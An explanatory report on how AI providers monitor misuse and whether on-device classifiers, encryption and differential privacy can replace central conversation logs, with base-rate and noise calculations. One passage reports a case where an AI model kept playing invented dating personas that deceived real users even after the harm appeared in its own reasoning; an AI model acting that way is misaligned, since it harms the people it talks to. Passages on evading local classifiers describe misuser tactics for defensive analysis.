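# Monitoring AI misuse at scale without centralising user conversations

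## What misuse monitoring has to do, and who can read a conversation

Misuse monitoring means finding harmful use of an AI system, either as it happens or afterwards. It ranges from catching one request for malware to noticing a slow rise in romance scams across millions of accounts. The companies that run the large chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), do most of this monitoring themselves. They mainly do it by centralising conversations, which means collecting them where the company can read them and keeping them for a while. Several techniques might do some of this monitoring without a central store of readable text, but how much depends on what the monitoring is supposed to achieve.

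### Log, classify, review

OpenAI's published retention rules for its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models, are a fair guide to ordinary practice. By default, OpenAI writes abuse monitoring logs for all API use. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as the output of a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories, here roughly "fine" and "possible violation"). OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company finds it reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party. Business customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Even under ZDR, if a scanner finds what looks like child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for a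 person to check.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for misuse. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because software can detect a warning sign without capturing the user's intent. They dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

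Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, works in a similar way. Authorised employees read flagged prompts on secured workstations, and a team manager has to approve the access. Under this kind of human review, staff don't browse conversations at will, but the text is kept in readable form and company policy determines who can open it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report from September 2026, describes an investigation that went far beyond one blocked request. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that resold access to Claude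 to dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a ZDR service to hide the content. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts outside the ZDR channel, and much of what Anthropic learned about the platform presumably came from those accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI labs and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

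### Five jobs under one word

That investigation involved quite different activities that people all call monitoring. It helps to separate monitoring into five jobs, because a technique that does one well can be useless for another.

The easiest task to describe is stopping a single request. A filter checks a prompt, or the answer the model is about to give, and allows or blocks it. The filter doesn't need a record of earlier requests or the user's name. But it can assess only the text it is checking, and sometimes that isn't enough. Two of the cases in Anthropic's report concern research on venoms and toxins that could have led to painkillers or to incapacitating agents. The biology classifier let most of it through by design, because nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from a highly technical question.

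To measure how common a known misuse is, a provider needs only a number, such as the share of its users who are writing phishing emails and how that share changed after the last model release. Enforcement figures are a poor substitute. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months, by its earlier count. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, a policy change or one very large farm of fake accounts. A measurement of how common misuse is must also cover conversations that no filter flagged.

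Discovering misuse that isn't on anyone's list is a separate task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp about scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI's investigators found the scams when they looked at the accounts, but they also found records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and talk of detention and escape attempts, all of which pointed to forced labour inside the operation. OpenAI does list trafficking among the harms it looks for, but a tool built only to count romance scams would have missed it. Anthropic's report describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In searches like these, a person or program has to go through text without knowing exactly what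 to look for, which is why tools built to find unlisted patterns, such as Anthropic's Clio, start from the conversations.

Linking activity across sessions and accounts matters when no single conversation reveals the misuse. The best example is again from Anthropic's report, which describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, some 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real users and produced about 2.36 million messages. The operator's instructions to the model read like those of any companion or roleplay app, and Anthropic writes that the deception and the money-making were not visible inside any exchange. It adds that in a few sampled cases the harm did come up in the model's reasoning, but the model continued in character. A better filter on single messages would not have helped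 much. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a larger operation, in which three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match.

The final task is to act against a person, through a warning, a ban or a report to the police. This takes an identity, or at least an account, and evidence strong enough to justify the action if the person objects. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* puts attribution, meaning working out who is behind the activity, between the investigation and the ban, and only "where the evidence allows". Of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appealed and 42,000 won, or about 11% of appeals. In the previous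 half-year, 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded, about 3%. Neither figure is an error rate for all bans, since most banned users never appeal and many presumably used throwaway accounts. Still, 42,000 is a lot of people to get wrong at first, and reviewers needed some record to look at to correct those decisions.

To compare the techniques, suppose that an AI system has 100 million users and that 10,000 of them (1 in 10,000) misuse it in one particular way. To stop harmful requests, the provider has to catch those 10,000 users' harmful prompts among everyone else's traffic. To measure the misuse, it has to count those users accurately enough to notice if the number rises to 12,000 next month. Discovery means finding this kind of misuse before anyone has described it. Linking could show that the 10,000 accounts belong to 400 operators with 25 accounts each, in which case the provider faces a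 few hundred organised adversaries rather than thousands of individual offenders. To act against the 10,000, the provider has to identify them while leaving the other 99,990,000 users alone.

### What "not centralising" can mean

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to a cloud model's server, but the model works on the text itself. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) points out that most commercial AI systems take their inputs unencrypted. He mentions two ways to avoid this. The model can run on the user's own device, or it can use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it and which some companies are trying to adapt to AI models. Either approach would prevent the provider from accessing conversations, so most of today's monitoring would no longer work.

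Short of that, a company that promises not to centralise conversations could be promising any of four things.

Not centralising conversations may mean that the text never leaves the device. This is possible when the model runs on the phone. With a cloud model, only the monitoring can stay on the phone. A small classifier there examines the conversation and reports either a label or nothing, but the prompt itself still goes to the server to be answered.

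Not centralising conversations may mean that the provider processes the text and doesn't keep it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention (ZDR) in this way. Filters on single requests work as before, since the text is in the server's memory while the model answers. Linking requests over time is harder because earlier ones aren't stored, and OpenAI says that its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. That gap is why Anthropic asks business customers to accept 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), and why OpenAI has been testing a replacement.

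Monitoring without centralising conversations may mean storing the text in a form that the provider's staff can't read. Software examines the stored conversations and sends people alerts without the conversations themselves. Who can read the text depends largely on who holds the encryption keys and what exceptions apply. In one of OpenAI's arrangements, the company stores encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". In another, the customer holds the keys and OpenAI has no copy.

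Or it may mean that only aggregates are released, such as counts, averages and lists of common topics. On its own this is the weakest of the promises, because it doesn't limit who can read the conversations. A provider that stores every conversation in plain text and publishes one total per month keeps this promise. How well users are protected from the provider depends on what stops it from looking at individual records, whether that is cryptography, hardware or a contract.

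Companies combine these, and their announcements don't always make clear which one a customer is getting. The differences become apparent when someone with legal power asks for the data.

### Why people object to the store

An archive can be used for purposes unrelated to the one it was built for. A thief who breaks in can take whatever it holds. Courts, police and litigants can also ask for its contents, and the best-documented case is a copyright suit.

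The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations brought similar claims. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete and logs that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended this general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

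The court ordered OpenAI to hand over logs as well as preserve them. According to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which gives OpenAI's side of the case, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. On 5 January 2026, the district court upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. In March, the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

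None of these users had any part in the dispute, but a court order overrode the promise to delete their conversations. OpenAI told ZDR customers that the order didn't affect their data, because the company had never stored it. The case is a clear test of the difference between deleting conversations later and never keeping them. It is less clear how well the encrypted arrangements would protect users. A court could presumably order a provider to preserve the encrypted text, then seek the key from whoever holds it.

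Police demands are fewer and more targeted. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 224, 75 and 10, and disclosed data in 146, 62 and 1 of them. The numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but content requests nearly doubled between the two periods and the other two kinds nearly tripled. Anthropic explains that a US agency can also ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days, which doesn't by itself oblige the provider to disclose anything.

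Other people object to the reviewers. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The privacy concern doesn't depend on whether the allegation is proven. De Mello Barreto compares chat logs with bank records, which US law has long required banks to keep, and notes that conversations with an AI can directly expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships. People who expect someone to read their conversations may not ask about an illness, a marriage or an immigration problem. This chilling effect is harder to document than a court order because logs don't include the questions people decided not to ask.

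The same archive can also help people with a grievance against the provider. In December 2026 a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, confidential. Eight victims died in the shooting. The judge ordered the conversations released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). If OpenAI had not kept the conversations, the court could not have released them, and outsiders would find it much harder to learn what the user had typed.

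### The tools, in plain words

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that safety does not require broad visibility into user data. He leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also lists what remains difficult, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Some of the techniques he and others have in mind are statistical, and the rest restrict who can see a computation.

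The statistical family rests on *differential privacy* (DP), a guarantee about how much the published result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A procedure $M$ with some randomness in it is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

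and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words: whatever the procedure outputs, it would have been almost as likely to output it without you. The number ε, the *privacy budget*, sets the meaning of "almost". At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 8 by nearly 3,000, which is not much of a promise. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The δ is a small extra allowance for outcomes in which the factor doesn't hold, and practitioners usually set it well below one divided by the number of people.

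Where the noise is added matters a great deal in practice. In *central DP*, a trusted party sees the raw data, computes the answer and adds noise once. For the count of 10,000 misusers at ε = 1, the standard method adds a random number, typically of size one or two, so the published figure might be 10,001 or 9,998. The count stays accurate, but users have to trust that party with their raw data. In *local DP*, each device adds noise to its own report before sending it, so no one else sees the raw data. However, the noise from 100 million devices adds up in the total and can hide a group as small as 10,000.

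A value of ε means little without the *privacy unit*, which is what the guarantee protects. This could be one upload, one conversation, or everything a person did in some period. Suppose a company announces ε = 0.1 per conversation. For a user with 50 conversations, the budgets can add up to ε = 5. The factor e^ε is then about 1.1 for a single conversation but can reach about 148 for the user's whole history.

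The other family limits who can see individual reports while a computer processes them. *Secure aggregation* is cryptography that lets a server learn the sum of many reports but no single report. In a common design, the devices mask their reports with agreed random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the reports together, so each report looks random but the total is correct. Secure aggregation doesn't protect the total. If 99 of 100 participants work together, they can subtract their own values from the total to find the last person's, so designers often add differential privacy.

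A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a server whose memory the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Conversations go in encrypted, a program inside decrypts and analyses them, and only the permitted result comes out. *Attestation* gives users a way to check that the right program is running. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which program the TEE is running, and the user's device can check the statement before it sends anything. A program that forwarded every prompt to the provider's staff would also pass this check if it were the program named in the statement. Attestation is therefore useful only if people outside the company can inspect the code and match it to the signed statement.

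## Classifiers that run on the user's device

Phones already check some photos, texts and calls for signs of harm without sending them to a server. If a program on the phone can also check AI conversations, nobody has to collect them first, which makes on-device checking the most direct alternative to a central store.

### From a score to a warning

A developer trains a small classifier on its own computers and ships it to phones in a software update. On the phone, the classifier scores each item, usually from 0 to 1, on how closely it resembles a known kind of harm. A threshold turns the score into a label. The phone can then warn the user, block the item, send a report or do nothing. Other people learn what happened only if the phone sends a report.

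Many scams, and many kinds of AI misuse, look harmless in any single message, so the program also needs a way to combine scores. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, describe a design for catching scammers in chat apps. A language model on the phone gives each message from the suspect, $m_1,\dots,m_T$, a score $S(m_t)$. The program can add up the scores, or it can keep a running average that favours recent messages:

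$$e_1=S(m_1),\qquad e_t=\phi\,S(m_t)+(1-\phi)\,e_{t-1},\qquad \phi=\frac{2}{T+1}$$

It then adds a score for the whole exchange, including the potential victim's replies, and flags the conversation if the result passes the threshold.

Adding up message scores can rank a long, harmless chat above a short scam. Sixty friendly messages at 0.02 each total 1.2, while a crude two-message scam at 0.5 each totals 1.0. Averaging fixes this by scoring the chat 0.02 and the scam 0.5, but it can hide a single high-scoring message in a long exchange. If fifty-nine messages score 0.02 and the sixtieth scores 0.9, the average is only about 0.035, and the program has to rely on the whole-exchange score to catch the scam.

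When the classifier flags a possible scam and the user consents, an AI assistant poses as the victim to keep the scammer busy. Flagged conversations stay on the phone, which uses them to improve its own copy of the model. The phone sends a server only encrypted changes to the model's internal numbers, and the server averages them with changes from other phones. This method, called federated learning, is one way to keep a classifier up to date without pooling the text. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from such changes, so the design adds differential-privacy noise to them.

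### What today's phones send

On Android, the SafetyCore component runs some of these classifiers. Google introduced it in October 2024 for phones with Android 9 or later, according to The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025). According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it classifies content only when an app requests it, and sends neither the content nor the result to Google's servers. Google Messages uses it to blur nude images. Google's Scam Detection and Apple's Communication Safety also classify content on the device.

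| Feature | What it checks | Default setting | What leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Content Warnings (Google Messages) | Images and videos, for nudity | On for teenagers and supervised accounts, off for adults | No images, videos or results go to Google |
| Scam Detection for messages (Google) | Texts from people outside the user's contacts | On | Nothing, unless the user reports the sender |
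| Scam Detection for calls (Google) | Suspicious calls from people outside the user's contacts | Off | No audio or transcript |
| Communication Safety (Apple) | Photos and videos, for nudity, gore and violence | On for under-18s | Nothing, unless the child reports the sender |

User reports are the most important exception to keeping messages on the device. When someone reports a scam text, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and the recent messages, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Under its policy, Google may also briefly process unencrypted messages to detect spam and use the resulting signals for training. When The Stack asked about this for *Google's anti-scam AI will analyse your texts and calls*, Google said that only messages flagged by users reach its servers for training. From iOS 27, a child who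 receives a nude image in iMessage or a FaceTime video call can report the sender. Apple then receives the content for review and may act against the sender's account or pass the report to the police.

In these systems, the classifier is designed to help the phone's owner. A victim, or a child who has received something unpleasant, has a reason to hand over the evidence, but someone asking a chatbot for help with phishing emails does not. In that case the owner is the person the monitor is meant to catch, and no one at the other end of the conversation is likely to report it. The provider learns nothing if the phone only warns its owner, but a phone that reports without asking is a different kind of product, and its errors matter much more.

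### Why most flags would be wrong

In the running example, 10,000 of 100 million users misuse the system. Suppose a classifier on every phone catches 90% of the misusers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users (its false positive rate). That would be a very good classifier for content as ambiguous as most AI misuse.

Suppose a classifier runs on the devices of 100 million users, 10,000 of whom are misusers. If it flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 misusers and 99,990 harmless users, so roughly 8% of its flags are right. Catching every misuser would raise that only to about 9%. For half the flags to be right with 90% of misusers caught, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless user in 11,000.

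Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the phone does after flagging someone. If it shows a warning, about 100,000 people will see it unnecessarily, and most will dismiss it. If it blocks the request, those people have to rephrase it. If it sends the user's name to the provider, reviewers get eleven innocent people for every misuser and may have no conversation to check.

The calculation also assumes one decision per user, while a real classifier would check every conversation. If each harmless user has 50 conversations a month and each conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 4.9% of users, or nearly 4.9 million people, get at least one. Waiting for a second flag before acting would cut the number to about 119,000, but only if the errors are independent. They often won't be, because someone like a crime novelist or a toxicology nurse is likely to set off the same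 classifier repeatedly.

### Counting misusers with an imperfect classifier

A provider that only wants to know how common a misuse is doesn't need every flag to be right. It can correct the total, much as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the true share of misusers, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of users flagged is

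$$p = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

The true rate is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the example, the flag rate $p$ is 0.10899%, so the true rate is 0.00899% divided by 0.899, which is 0.01%, or 10,000 users. This estimate is correct even though 92% of the flags are wrong.

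The formula is only accurate if the developer knows the false positive rate, $f$, extremely precisely. Suppose the developer measured a rate of 0.10% in testing, but the real rate is 0.11%. The extra 0.01 percentage points amount to about 10,000 people, as many as there are actual misusers, so the formula returns about 21,000 misusers. If the real rate is 0.09%, it returns about minus 1,100. This error arises before anyone adds noise for privacy, and better cryptography wouldn't fix it.

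To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer would need correct labels for roughly 380,000 randomly chosen harmless users. Someone would have to look at what those users wrote, which the system is meant to avoid. The developer could use volunteers' conversations or invented ones instead, but these might not trigger false alarms at the same rate as the public's.

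A change in the number of misusers is easier to measure than the number itself. If the false positive rate stays the same from one month to the next, false positives largely cancel out when the provider compares the months. A rise from 10,000 to 12,000 misusers adds about 1,800 flags, while chance variation between two months is a few hundred, so the provider could see the rise even with a poor estimate of the total. But an increase of 0.0018 percentage points in the false positive rate would also add 1,800 flags. A news story about phishing could easily cause such an increase by prompting many people to ask how it works.

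### How accurate are models that fit on a phone?

Google's tests suggest that larger models detect scam calls better. During the trial of Scam Detection for calls, Pixel 9 phones ran Gemini Nano, a language model built to fit on a phone, and older Pixels ran smaller classifiers. Gemini Nano did better, and Google extended the feature to more Pixel 9 users, but its announcement gives no error rates for either. Google's support page, *Use Scam Detection*, says only that the feature is "not 100% accurate". Google also warns that its nudity filter can miss nude images and flag harmless ones.

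According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages every month. This figure counts every call or message that Android blocked or warned about, whether or not it was actually a scam. Without the false positive rate, nobody can tell how many were scams.

Research papers do report accuracy, though often for larger models. Hossain and colleagues cite one study that used GPT models on transcripts of live calls and reached 92%, and another that gave a model access to policy documents and reached 98%. If 92% accuracy means that the system wrongly flags 8% of harmless users, it would wrongly flag 8 million people in the standing example, and about one flag in 870 would be right. At 98%, it would still wrongly flag 2 million. Accuracy on a test set where scams are common is a poor guide to accuracy in a population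 where misuse is rare, and a phone-sized model would presumably do somewhat worse.

How well a classifier works may also depend on the user's language, country and phone. Google's Scam Detection for messages began in English in three countries and has since expanded to more than 20, with support for languages including Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. But its stronger Gemini model checks texts only on recent high-end phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Google says this model is better at spotting job-offer and romance scams, in which the scammer builds trust slowly and gives few of the usual warning signs. A Portuguese speaker with a cheap phone is therefore likely to have weaker protection against these scams.

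Error rates that differ between groups can also distort the count. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users write in a language where the false positive rate is 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The classifier raises 20,000 extra false flags, twice the number of misusers. These users make up a tenth of the total but receive a quarter of all false flags, so misuse looks unusually common among them to the provider.

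Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that when a model runs on people's phones, its developers can't easily tell how often it makes mistakes in real use or whether it misclassifies text containing new regional slang. Google plans to measure SafetyCore's performance through encrypted totals from many phones. These totals could show that flags have suddenly doubled in one region, but Google would still need evidence of whether the flags are correct, such as how often users dismiss a warning.

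### When the owner is the adversary

Someone who wants to misuse a system can turn the classifier off. Google and Apple let adults turn theirs off, which makes sense for a feature meant to protect them. Most of the users who can't are children. Parents control the setting on supervised Android accounts, and children under 13 with Apple devices need a parent's passcode to view a blurred image if the family has set one. These controls work because someone other than the user has authority over the device.

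A chatbot company could make its classifier compulsory by building it into the app. Users could still modify the app, block its reports or reach the model another way. The company could demand proof from the phone's hardware that the classifier had run, but many customers call the model from their own servers rather than from a phone. Users can also easily forge reports from devices they control.

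People can study a classifier on their own device to find ways past it, even if nobody can switch it off. To get past a filter on a company's server, a misuser has to send requests to the company, and a run of blocked attempts may attract attention. With a local copy of the classifier, the same person can try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that scores below the threshold. An organised group needs to do this only once and can share the result with all its accounts. The developer can ship an updated classifier, but the group can then test that one too.

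Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may run with no monitor. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run such a model without going through its developer, so the developer doesn't receive the prompts and has no account to ban. An app built around the model may include a classifier, but the user can load the same weights into software without one.

This gap also affects the figures for monitored systems. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 misusers in the running example get tired of warnings and switch to a model on their own computers. The provider's count falls by 30% to 7,000, but the total amount of misuse stays the same. The provider cannot tell from measurements on its own system whether those 3,000 people stopped misusing AI or moved elsewhere.

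### Apple's plan and the case against it

The argument over compulsory classifiers began with photo scanning. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service, by comparing them with a list of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Security researchers call this *client-side scanning*, meaning that the user's device checks content for someone else's purposes, typically before encrypting it. A cryptographic threshold would have kept Apple from examining matches until an account had a set number of them.

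Apple announced Communication Safety at the same time as its iCloud photo scanner, and many people confused the two. In an FAQ, Apple stressed that Communication Safety checked images in Messages on child accounts and that the scanner affected only people who stored their photos in iCloud (MacRumors, *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning*, 2021). The more important difference was that Communication Safety warned the family, while the photo scanner would eventually have reported the owner.

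Researchers soon extracted a version of Apple's fingerprinting program from its software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, as TidBITS reported in *Apple explains pullback from CSAM photo scanning* (2023). Meanwhile, Apple extended Communication Safety to videos and more apps and turned it on by default for all child accounts.

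The best-known critique is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by the cryptographers and security researchers Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues. It points out that a phone holds much more than its owner ever sends to anyone, and that once a scanner is installed, only policy and software settings keep it away from the rest. The scanner can look for any kind of content, so whoever controls the list of fingerprints, or the model, can target political images as easily as abuse images, and outsiders can't readily inspect a secret list. Adversaries also have the scanner on their own devices, so they can learn to evade it or craft harmless files that set it off. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, summarises the conclusion as bulk interception spread across every device.

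Child-protection groups reject much of this. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection points out that Apple already scans for sensitive photos on the device, and that the messaging app Signal has processed fingerprints of the phone numbers in users' address books to find their contacts. It says the claim that Apple withdrew because people had hijacked the system is speculation. It also calls the comparison with spyware "completely false and misleading", because scanning a phone's content doesn't give anyone else access to the phone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies abuse images online, argues that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

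The defenders are right that a local check is not spyware in itself. Communication Safety has run for years without reporting its results to Apple. But the critics' main objection, which this example doesn't address, is to scanners that report to someone else and lists that the owner can't inspect. Matching is also easier to defend than classification, because it compares fingerprints with those of confirmed images, and accidental matches can be very rare. Detecting new images, or adults grooming children in text, requires a classifier, and the base-rate problem returns. Detecting AI misuse mostly requires classifiers too, since no list of confirmed phishing prompts would cover the next one.

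### Where the European law stands

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call "Chat Control", that would let authorities compel messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for abuse images and grooming. ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) called such a requirement incompatible with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message.

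Governments have since retreated from parts of the EU scanning proposal. A July 2025 draft limited the scanning duty to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The researchers still objected, warning in a letter that current detectors would produce too many false positives and false negatives when applied to hundreds of millions of users. The warning is quoted in *‘Danger to Democracy’* by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, replaced the explicit duty to scan with voluntary scanning, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

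Voluntary scanning also needs a legal basis in the EU, and the previous one expired on 3 April 2026. More than 245 organisations protested against the lapse in Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026). In July the EU restored the legal basis until 3 April 2028 but exempted end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under these rules.

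The permanent law is still under negotiation. At least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) and the anoni.net community, Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages, which would probably have excluded client-side scanning too.

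That agreement now looks less secure. A leaked text published on 1 December 2026 showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says this could allow providers to check messages on the device before encrypting them (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the interim rules and their exemption for encrypted apps remain in force until April 2028.

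## Local differential privacy: adding noise before anything is sent

Local differential privacy lets a provider estimate how many users are flagged without getting a usable list of them. Each phone sometimes changes its classifier's label at random before sending it. Nobody can rely on any single answer, but the provider knows how often phones change their answers and can correct the total. The provider couldn't count anything if phones sent no labels, but the true labels would give it a list of users, most of them flagged wrongly.

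### Randomised response, step by step

The basic method is a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for questions people don't like answering truthfully. Suppose the provider wants to know how many users wrote phishing emails with its AI this month. Each phone has a true answer, yes or no. It sends that answer with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

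and otherwise sends the opposite. At ε = 1, $p$ is about 73%. A misuser's phone then answers yes 73% of the time and a harmless user's phone 27% of the time. The first probability is $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.7, times the second, which is the most that differential privacy allows.

To estimate the true share of misusers, $\pi$, from the share of yes answers, $y$, the server uses the same correction as for an imperfect classifier, with a sensitivity of $p$ and a false positive rate of $1-p$:

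$$\hat\pi=\frac{y-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

This time the server knows the false positive rate exactly, because the system's designers chose it.

In the running example, 100 million phones with no misusers among them would send about 26,894,000 yes answers at ε = 1. With 10,000 misusers, they would send about 4,600 more, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 4,400. Dividing the 4,600 and the 4,400 by $2p-1$, which is 0.46, gives an estimate of 10,000 misusers with a typical error of about 9,600.

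The general formula follows from the same steps. Each answer has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the share of yes answers among $n$ phones has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The correction divides this by $2p-1$:

$$\text{standard error of }\hat\pi=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{(2p-1)\sqrt n}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt n}$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives the error in the number of users, and this error grows with $\sqrt n$. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth. At ε = 1, the provider's estimate of its 10,000 misusers would be negative about one time in seven.

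Under central DP with the same ε, the error would be about ±1.4 users, because a trusted party adds noise only once. Under local DP, each of the 100 million phones adds its own noise. Most of it cancels out, but the remaining error is thousands of times larger than under central DP.

| ε | Chance that a phone sends its true answer | Error in the count, 100 million users | Users needed for a 10% error, if 1 in 10,000 is a misuser |
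|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | ±100,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 73.1% | ±9,600 | 9.2 billion |
| 2 | 88.1% | ±4,300 | 1.8 billion |
| 4 | 98.2% | ±1,400 | 190 million |
| 8 | 99.97% | ±180 | 3.4 million |

At ε = 1, reducing the error to 10% would take more users than there are people on Earth. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), which describes a Google system of this kind, gives a similar figure for a different test. It calculates that detecting an item held by 0.01% of users takes 10 billion reports at ε of about 1.1.

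At ε = 4, the count becomes usable. The provider would estimate 10,000 ± 1,400 misusers. But a rise to 12,000 next month would be hard to distinguish from chance, since the difference between the two counts has an error of about ±1,950. The privacy guarantee is also much weaker, because the likelihoods of an answer can now differ by a factor of 55.

This assumes that each phone's label is correct and that the phone follows the protocol. In practice, the label comes from the phone's classifier, so the errors from the previous section remain. With the example classifier from that section, the server would first estimate the number of flagged phones, about 109,000, and then correct for the classifier's errors. This correction increases the privacy noise from ±9,600 to about ±10,700. Any mistake about the classifier's false positive rate would add further error to the estimate.

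### Why a cleverer protocol doesn't help

Randomised response is so simple that it seems easy to improve on. For a single yes-or-no question, it isn't.

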